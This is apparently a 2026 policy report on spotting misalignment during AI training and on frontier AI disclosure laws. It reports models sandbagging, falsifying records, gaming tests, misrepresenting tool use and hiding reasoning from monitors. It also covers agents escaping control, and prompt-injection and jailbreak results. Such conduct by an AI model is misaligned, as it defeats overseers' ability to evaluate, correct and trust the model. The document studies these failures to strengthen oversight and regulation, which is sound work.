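*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. The researchers trained several open models to write insecure code, and saved and tested a checkpoint every 5 steps over 40 steps. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before the wider misbehaviour appeared. In five of the seven cases where it appeared, the developer could have avoided it by stopping training early, while keeping at least 90% of the task performance.

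This is encouraging for fixing the problem, but it also means that the early checkpoints gave little warning, because they looked safe only a few steps before the models became misaligned. A developer that tested only once, halfway through, could have reached the wrong conclusion. Frequent tests would have found the turning point.

Tests that are run frequently must use little compute, and such tests can fail badly on particular models. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) covers 312 checkpoints from 24 fine-tuning runs on four open models, with half of the runs harmless by design. One automatic detector missed only 6 of the 96 dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 7 of the 216 safe ones. But four of those six misses were among the Qwen model's eight dangerous checkpoints. A simpler detector missed all eight and flagged every safe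 checkpoint of the Mistral model, even though the researchers had calibrated it separately for each model. An average error rate is therefore of limited use to a developer, who needs to know how well the test works on the model it is training.

Both experiments used short fine-tuning runs on open models. In OpenAI's o3 study, which is closer to frontier practice, a late checkpoint from reinforcement learning was a poor guide to the released model's behavior. In a test where the model could falsify records to avoid a penalty, the rate of misconduct fell from 95.2% at the checkpoint to 0.7% at release. But in a test where a high score would stop the model's release, deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

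In the record-falsifying test, the share of samples in which the model reasoned about how people might grade or watch it also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the improvement came from the model learning to behave well for good reasons or learning to stop writing such thoughts down.

The OLMo study found a similar swing between training stages. The model's stated awareness of tests was about 1% in pre-training, rose when the model learned from example answers, fell sharply when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning. Someone who tested only after the third stage would have thought the problem was solved. OLMo is much smaller than frontier models, and the third stage has only one public checkpoint, so the exact pattern may not generalise. But it is another reason to test after every stage and keep the results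 for comparison.

### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

Some dangerous behaviour is so rare that even a good test of ordinary size will probably miss it. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 100,000 episodes, where an episode is one attempt at one task. In a test of 10,000 episodes, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 10%. A training run of 10 million episodes would contain about 100 cases.

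A test can also find no cases when the true rate is above zero. If that rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no cases in 10,000 episodes is (1 − *r*)^10,000. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 3 in 10,000, so a developer that sees no cases can conclude only that the rate is probably below that. Ten million episodes would still contain nearly 3,000 cases at a rate just under 3 in 10,000.

| Episodes examined | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 behaviour | If no cases appear, the rate is probably below |
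|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 3 in 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 million | almost certain | 3 in 10 million |

A developer should look for warning signs during training, because the training run is by far the largest sample it will have before release. Suppose a behaviour occurs on average once in every 100,000 episodes of a 10-million-episode run. If software read every episode and recognised the behaviour whenever it occurred, there would be a 95% chance of finding a case within the first 300,000 episodes, or 3% of the run, when the developer could still change what it rewards. If the developer waited until the end and ran a test of 10,000 episodes, it would have a 10% chance of detecting the behaviour, which would already have occurred about 100 times during training.

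Real monitors make mistakes, which matter a great deal when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million episodes contain the behaviour, and a monitor catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1 harmless episode in 1,000. It would flag 90 real cases and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be real. Staff could not sensibly treat each alarm as an emergency, so a second, more careful check would have to sort them first.

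The calculation also assumes that the rate is constant and that episodes are independent. A behaviour may appear only late in training, so finding none of it in the first 3% is no reason to stop looking. Agents may also copy one another, as OpenAI's did in July. Copied behaviour comes in clusters with long gaps between them, so a clean sample is even weaker evidence than the table suggests.

### Forecasting from a small sample

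A simple count of harmful answers ignores how close some harmless answers came to being harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability *p* that the model would respond to each query with the harmful behaviour. They converted *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), and found that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. A developer can fit this line to a small test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

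In a simplified example with invented numbers, the worst query in 100 produces the behaviour 0.1% of the time, and the worst in 1,000 produces it 1% of the time. The scores are −1.93 and −1.53, a rise of 0.4 for each tenfold increase in queries. Extending the line gives −1.12 for the worst in 10,000 and −0.72 for the worst in 100,000, or probabilities of about 5% and 13%. So even if the model almost always refused in testing, we would expect one user out of 100,000 to find a question that produces the behaviour about one time in eight.

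Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk over 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is useful for deciding whether to investigate a model, but too rough to certify it as safe. The method works only for behaviours that someone has already named. It also assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, but people trying to misuse a model will change their questions until something works.

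Williams and colleagues estimated how often new models would misbehave after release, then compared the estimates with what happened. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply, had the new model write a new one, and used software to grade it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's models between August 2025 and March 2026. Among behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. Its estimates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the true rates.

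For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model. The biggest miss was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browsing tool to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they may be able to fix. The limit set by the size of the simulation is harder to fix. They note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

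All of these forecasts were for models that OpenAI later released. A developer could run the same test on a checkpoint, but the evidence from o3 suggests that the forecast would hold only until the next stage of training.

### Reading the reasoning, and counting the cheats

Chain-of-thought monitoring lets a developer search the whole training run. In 2025 OpenAI described an early version, in which agents had to make partly written programs pass automated tests and a second model read their reasoning, actions and final answers. The second model was very good at flagging attempts to get around the tests. During training the agents also found two cheats that worked in nearly all training tasks, and staff noticed both.

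A count of cheats like these is a good warning sign because it shows what the training process is rewarding. The cleanest count uses tasks that no one can complete honestly, so every pass must be a cheat. But the count includes only cheats the monitor recognises. *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI's paper on this work, reports that agents found more complex and harder-to-detect cheats as the company scaled up reinforcement learning. If a developer fixes each cheat it spots, the count will fall but the subtler cheats will remain. This is one reason Shevlane and colleagues wanted fixes to address the cause of a problem and not just the score.

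A problem can also grow while the overall count stays low or steady. While o3's awareness of tests rose tenfold, its rate of successful cheating across the training tasks stayed very low. In the run behind the July incident, the total amount of unauthorised contact between agents barely changed while its more serious forms increased. Counting cheats separately by type and severity is better than relying on a single total.

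Monitors need testing too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 trying to defeat some of Anthropic's monitors for its internal agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about.

### When the reasoning stops being informative

A model's written reasoning is useful evidence as long as training does not teach the model to censor it. In reinforcement learning, programs called graders score the model's work. If a grader has access to the reasoning and lowers the score when the model writes that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it.

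In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let graders read the reasoning of some recent models during training. It found the error after building a tool to detect such mistakes and running it on past training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026). For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes.

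OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small. Access to the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and a measure of how much a monitor can learn from the model's reasoning stayed roughly constant. For another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, the company repeated the training and found no effect on this measure.

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern. The remaining concern is that the training could have suppressed rare behaviour. If the model had mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader had marked it down each time, that would be 1.5% × 0.1%, or 15 episodes in a million. That is too few to show up in the averages, but in a very large run it might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the desire. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed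 such behaviour at perhaps 3%. Outsiders cannot easily refine this estimate, because it depends on the amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret.

Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of the reasoning of three models (Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) to the reward process and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier, smaller error had already affected Opus 4.6.

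In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, OpenAI argues that current models are bad at controlling what their reasoning shows, which makes deliberate concealment less likely. This may change as models improve, so developers need to measure it regularly. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's test data for measuring how informative a model's reasoning is, along with some of the code. Any developer could use these on each checkpoint. A developer that also checks for accidental grading of the reasoning during a training run, rather than afterwards, can still go back to a checkpoint from before the grading began.

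### What staff notice

Automatic tests check for things someone thought of in advance, but people sometimes notice other things. OpenAI's researchers had to read a great many transcripts by hand before they found that o3 had started to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was overseeing it. A human team also noticed an agent using the message board in May.

OpenAI's governance framework lists employee escalation among its ways of detecting a safety incident, alongside automatic monitoring and user complaints. Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff anonymously report possible breaches to the officer in charge of it. Such a channel suits an employee who thinks the company is breaking its own rules. It is less suited to reporting odd behavior that may not breach any policy, such as an AI agent leaving a note for another agent. An employee who sees this needs somewhere to report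 it without accusing anyone.

Staff can read only a tiny fraction of a run of 10 million episodes, so they are unlikely to find a rare behaviour unless a monitor flags it. They may also fail to recognise a warning sign, or keep quiet about it because a release is close. Companies have published very little about how many warning signs staff report, or how often these reports come before the first automatic alarm.

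## What do current laws require developers to publish and file?

Four sets of rules now matter most to frontier developers. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its main duties start a year later. The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies over them since 2 August 2026.

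The three state laws share most of their wording. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models in these states as everywhere else.

Many summaries of New York's RAISE Act describe an earlier version. The legislature passed it in June 2025, the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes, and the amendment making those changes became law on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 2025 text would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced that text with one close to California's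 law, removing the ban and cutting the maximum fines to a tenth.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework | August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations for the heavier duties |
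| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | None |
| Framework | Public | Public | Public | Sent to the AI Office |
| Model report | Public, due by release | Public, due by release | Public, due by release | Sent to the AI Office, due by release |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission, through its AI Office |
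| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Which companies and models

In California, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. New York and Illinois count operations the same way.

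None of the three laws counts the computing power a model uses after training to work through a customer's problem. Much of the recent gain in ability comes from this computing power, so the threshold may gradually become a worse guide to which models are dangerous. California's legislators seem to have expected something like this, since SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions.

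The revenue threshold creates a different gap, because a new company with billions of dollars in investment but few customers could train one of the most powerful models in the world without having to publish a framework or any account of its safety tests. It would still have to publish a basic report on each model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers, so the state would have to use some other law to punish a smaller one that ignored these duties.

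The EU sets its compute threshold ten times lower and has no revenue test. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. A company can argue that its model is an exception. Article 53 applies to general-purpose models whether or not they exceed the threshold. It requires companies to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform businesses that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

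These articles are short and general. The details are in the code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025 and which has a chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

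### The framework

All three state laws require a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework covering the same ten topics. The company must describe the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies at those thresholds, and its use of outsiders to check both. It must explain how it reviews this evidence before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover security for unreleased models, incident response, risks from internal use, and how it makes sure staff follow the rules. Finally, it must explain how it takes account of recognised standards and when it updates the framework.

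The laws leave the specifics of the framework to the company. A developer could set a very high danger threshold and still comply, as long as it described the threshold. But the company must also follow its framework, and a large developer that breaks its own framework is liable to the same penalty as one that never publishes one. Many companies had already published frameworks voluntarily, as the findings in SB 53 acknowledge, but nobody could fine them for ignoring those frameworks.

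This gives a company's lawyers a reason to promise less. A company can easily break a commitment to test a model every month during training, but a commitment to test it "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break. New York's law may weaken this incentive slightly, because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California and Illinois require them to describe how they approach it. Nobody will know whether "in detail" makes a difference until New York challenges a vague framework.

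Developers can also change their frameworks, but they must publish any materially changed version, with their reasons, within 30 days. The text does not clearly require them to publish before the change takes effect. A company could therefore drop a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and explain the change on 31 March. The public would eventually find out, but a safeguard that a company can drop just before a release is weak protection against the pressure that OpenAI's employees complained about before the July incident.

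Companies that sign the EU code also write a framework, which covers similar topics, including the trigger points for testing during development. They must complete it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before they put the model on the market. They then have five business days to send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission.

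### The report on each model

Under the state laws, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. A company below the revenue threshold has to include only seven items: its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Customers would expect most of this information on a product page, and none of it shows whether the model is dangerous.

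A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. These can go in the system card it would publish anyway. The laws set no minimum level of detail for the summaries, so a company that reported a test score but left out how hard its testers had tried would probably comply. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which should make it easier to compare companies.

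The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so a company can publish it when it releases the model. Deployment means making the model available to any third party for use. Giving a few business customers early access counts, but giving an outside group access mainly for testing does not. A substantially modified model also needs a report. The company's own framework sets out how it decides when a modification is substantial, which matters for companies that update their models every few weeks.

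Illinois's start date for transparency reports is unclear. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the framework and yearly independent audits from 1 January 2028, but gives no separate date for the transparency report. On a literal reading, reports would be due from 2027 with the rest of the Act. But a large developer's report must summarise assessments made under its framework, which Illinois does not require until 2028. The ambiguity will probably have little effect, because the same companies will already have to produce nearly identical reports in California and New York.

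The EU report is more demanding. Under the code, a company describes the model and its behaviour, then documents how it identified, analysed and reduced each systemic risk, including the results of its evaluations and any reports from outside evaluators. It must also justify its decision to go ahead by explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable, how much margin for error it allowed, and what would make that conclusion no longer hold. EU officials therefore receive the company's reasoning as well as its results, while readers in the United States get mainly the results.

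The EU report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, it may accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest.

### What is due before release

The table below lists the duties at each stage of a model's life. It leaves out the framework, a standing document that covers every stage.

| Stage | Three US states | EU |
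|---|---|---|
| Before or during training | New York and Illinois: a statement of who owns the company and whom to contact, from 2027 | Notice to the Commission that a model has crossed or will cross 10^25 operations |
| Internal use | Confidential summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months | Little or nothing if the model never goes on the market |
| Release | Public transparency report | Model report to the AI Office |
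| After release | Incident reports, and a new transparency report after a substantial modification | Incident reports and updates to the model report |

New York and Illinois bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This is the earliest duty in any of the state laws, but it has little to do with safety. The statement lists the company's names and offices, three contacts and, for a private company, everyone who owns at least 5% of it. A company that fails to file pays $1,000 a day. The contacts will help an official who needs to reach a developer quickly, but the statement does not show whether a training run is under way.

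The EU notice is much more useful for this purpose. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or the company learns that it will. Companies usually know in advance because they allocate computing power long before they use it, so the AI Office can learn about a large training run while it is still in progress. No US authority has been able to count on that since President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

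None of the four regimes routinely requires a developer to disclose what its tests find during training. For example, OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the July 2026 attack, so SB 53 would never have required a transparency report on it. OpenAI's framework did have to cover internal use, and the company had to send the state summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments it had made of that use. Beyond that, it would have had to tell the state about the model only if a critical safety incident had occurred.

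### Why Europe sends its reports to a regulator

The AI Act follows the EU's product safety laws, in which a manufacturer keeps a technical file and shows it to the authorities on request. The AI Office is meant to act on what it reads, and can demand more documents, test the model itself, and tell a company to restrict or withdraw the model. To do any of this, it needs details of weak safeguards and failed tests that a company could not safely publish. The Act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

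The US states had no comparable regulator to receive reports. California assigned the task to its Office of Emergency Services, and Illinois to its emergency management agency. New York created an office within its Department of Financial Services, which mainly supervises banks and insurers. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts how California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a more ambitious safety bill, and convened a group of experts to propose another approach. The law that followed relies on publication, backed by the Attorney General's power to sue over a false statement or a broken promise.

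The two systems overlap somewhat. The states take some reports in confidence, and the EU code calls for companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It would make sense to require both a full report for a capable regulator and a public version that outsiders can check. The largest developers will in effect have to produce both from now on because they sell in Europe and the United States.

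### What a company stands to lose

The state penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies that face them. A $1 million fine would be 0.2% of revenue for a developer that makes $500 million and 0.005% for one that makes $20 billion. The EU's maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in turnover would be €600 million. A state could bring several violations at once, but the laws do not explain how to count them. It is unclear, for example, whether a report that stays unpublished for three months is one violation or one for each day.

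Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties in California and Illinois, and New York's Act also bars private lawsuits. A company in Hugging Face's position could not recover its losses under any of the three laws, though it could still sue on other grounds.

A fine is also the only sanction for breaking the disclosure rules in SB 53. The law gives courts no power to halt a release or order a company to improve its testing. (It does allow court orders to protect whistleblowers.)

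### Enforcement so far

By December 2026, only California and the EU could have enforced these duties. California has sued a frontier developer over the safety of its testing, but apparently not under SB 53's penalty provisions.

The state opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August. At the end of September it served OpenAI with a subpoena, and the Attorney General's office said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The Attorney General said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). The lawsuit followed on 16 November.

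The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests ran under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. SB 53 may still matter to the case indirectly, because it bans misleading statements of this general kind when they concern catastrophic risk, and California's unfair competition law can cover breaches of other statutes.

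California probably chose older laws because of the remedies they offer. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and to give up profits from the conduct he objects to, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53 offers neither remedy. It also sets its threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than the attack on Hugging Face caused.

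OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July. The complaint cites some of OpenAI's own publications against it, which is fair in a lawsuit, but other companies will notice that being open can hurt them. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the view of Bonta's office that nobody knows the full scale of the problem because OpenAI has not answered the office's detailed questions. If that is right, SB 53's reports and summaries did not give the state what it needed, and it had to rely on a subpoena.

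In Europe, the Commission has to send a company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine. It gained the power to fine only in August 2026, so a fine before 2027 would be surprisingly quick. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The AI Office's requests for documents are likely to matter sooner, but they need not be public, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the regulator is active.

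### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the European model. Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of an AI system whose training compute passes a threshold, which the government has set at 10^26 operations. They must also have a system for responding to safety incidents. Companies must send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT but need not publish them. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

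China's rules are based on the content a service might spread. Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023), a company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Article 19 requires companies to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. The rules have no computing threshold. They exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a powerful model used only internally.

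### The federal position

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI. The most developed proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published on 4 June 2026. It uses the same revenue threshold as the state laws and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that large developers would have to publish a framework, disclose their risk assessments before each release and hire licensed auditors every six months. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day. A developer that filed a report a month late could be fined about $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

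In exchange, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Companies generally want this kind of federal override of state law, called pre-emption, because one set of rules is easier to follow than fifty. States could still regulate how people use AI, and general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights would survive. Trahan's office described the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), critics object that federalizing these laws is hard to distinguish from abolishing them.

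As written, the draft sets tougher penalties and requires more frequent auditor visits than any state law. But states would lose the ability to respond to new developments. New York's office, for instance, can add reporting requirements by regulation, while Congress could take years to do the same. The federal duties and the freeze on state laws would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

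The state laws already allow for a federal standard, at least in part. California and New York can let a company meet their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its whole Act, but only if that rule also required independent audits at least as strict as the Act's.

The House draft has since been split into separate bills. Eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules went into a separate FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. Any bill that has not passed when the present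 Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

A Senate discussion draft from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, would override state laws on catastrophic risk and impose a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. This duty goes further than disclosure because a court could consider whether a company's framework was good enough, whereas under SB 53 a company can avoid a penalty by following a weak framework.

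Congress has rejected simpler forms of pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill also failed. In December 2025 President Trump tried to discourage state laws with an executive order directing the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. He prefers voluntary commitments from the industry. At the end of September 2026 the heads or senior executives of six large companies signed a statement of principles with him that promises "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

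Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. They will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A disclosure law would therefore need some Republican votes and probably the President's signature. Disclosure may be the easiest part of AI policy to agree on. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already supported transparency and outside audits.

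Pre-emption will be harder to settle. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may act faster than Congress. Each new state law strengthens the companies' case for a single federal rule, but it also means more states have laws that such a rule could override.

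## What should a report on safety tests and safeguards contain?

Since state laws set no minimum level of detail, each company decides how much to tell readers. A report is useful if an outside expert could use it to argue that the company reached the wrong conclusion. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies before writing *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for such readers. Its 28 criteria cover question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological abilities, but many would also suit tests for other dangers.

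### The parts of a usable report

A report should start with the danger, because readers can't interpret a score without knowing who might do what with the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends stating who might misuse the model, what that person can already do, which obstacle the model removes and which remain. It also helps to include an example question. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gave a score on 33 private questions about biological weapons, but Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that readers could not tell whether the questions asked the model to recall facts or to plan a project.

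The company should also say what score would change its behaviour, and fix that threshold before testing. Otherwise it can look at the result and draw the line just above it. Human scores are a common yardstick. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. (On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version.)

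The report should also give the date, the model version the company tested and the safeguards that were on. Behaviour can change a lot between checkpoints, as it did with o3. A company that tests only the version with safeguards learns little about what the model could do once somebody finds a jailbreak.

A report can easily state how many people worked on elicitation, for how long, with what tools, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped. The format of the test also matters. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later asked both models to identify every correct answer. This time o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden a real improvement.

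Results need a margin of error. A score of 60% on 20 questions is compatible with a true success rate from about 40% to 80%. With 500 questions, the range narrows to about 56% to 64%.

For safeguards, the report should say who attacked them, for how long, how many attempts they made, and what the company fixed afterwards. The number of attempts matters because an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text on a web page or in an email to try to hijack an AI agent. The share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would have had a 98% chance of succeeding at least once before the improvement and a 19% chance after it. With 1,000 attempts, the chance after the improvement would still be 88%.

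The report should then explain what the company decided, who made the decision, and what could still go wrong. McCaslin and colleagues also ask the company to say what evidence would prove its conclusion false. Finally, the report should describe the role of outsiders, including whether they were free to publish what they found. "Tested by independent experts" could mean two days with the public product or six weeks with an unrestricted model.

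### The same finding, reported twice

Here is an invented finding as a company might report it today.

> We tested the model extensively for biological risk. It scored below expert level on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Our safeguards blocked the vast majority of harmful requests, and outside experts also tested them. We concluded that the model was safe to release.

Here is the same finding in a usable form.

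> We tested whether the model could help someone with a science degree but no laboratory training to fix failed experiments while making a known pathogen. On 3 March we decided that a score below 40% would be strong evidence that it could not, and that at 40% or above we would apply our full safeguards. Virologists average 55% on this test. In April we tested the copy saved on 8 April, with its refusal training removed, on 200 questions. With simple prompts it scored 31%. Two engineers then spent ten working days improving the prompts and tools, which raised the score to 44% (95% confidence interval 37% to 51%). The last three days added 1 point. With our safeguards on, the filters missed 14 of 2,000 harmful requests. We suspend an account after five blocked requests. Six testers from an outside firm spent 40 hours each looking for jailbreaks and found two. We fixed one. The other, which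 splits a request across many messages, still works. On 12 May our safety committee voted 4 to 1 for release and the chief executive agreed. The member who voted against wanted to fix the remaining jailbreak first. We will restrict access if we see anyone using that jailbreak.

Everything in the vague version is true, since the model did score below the experts and 1,986 out of 2,000 is a vast majority. But readers would learn only that the company ran some tests and was satisfied, not that the model had crossed the company's own threshold, that a known jailbreak still worked, or that a member of the safety committee had voted against release.

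The usable version lets a reader check the reasoning. With simple prompts, the confidence interval would have been about 25% to 37%, entirely below the 40% threshold, so a company that stopped there would have reported strong evidence of safety. Ten more days of work reversed that conclusion. By then the score had almost stopped rising, so more of the same work would probably have added little, though a different method might have raised it further.

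The reader can also work out how much protection the filters give. They miss 0.7% of harmful requests, so someone who could send 200 would have about a 75% chance of getting at least one through. Suspending accounts after five blocked requests cuts that chance to about 3.5% per account, but using 20 accounts raises it to about 50%. The reader would still need to know how easily one person can open 20 accounts, and whether the company trained the model further between 8 April and its release.

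The usable version is a little over 200 words long. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough.

### Explaining the decision to release

A report should cover the company's decision as well as the test results, because the decision is the part most likely to go wrong. Readers need to know who had the final say, whom they had to consult, whether anyone objected and how long the decision-makers had to study the results. A team that received the results two days before the launch could hardly have changed the plan.

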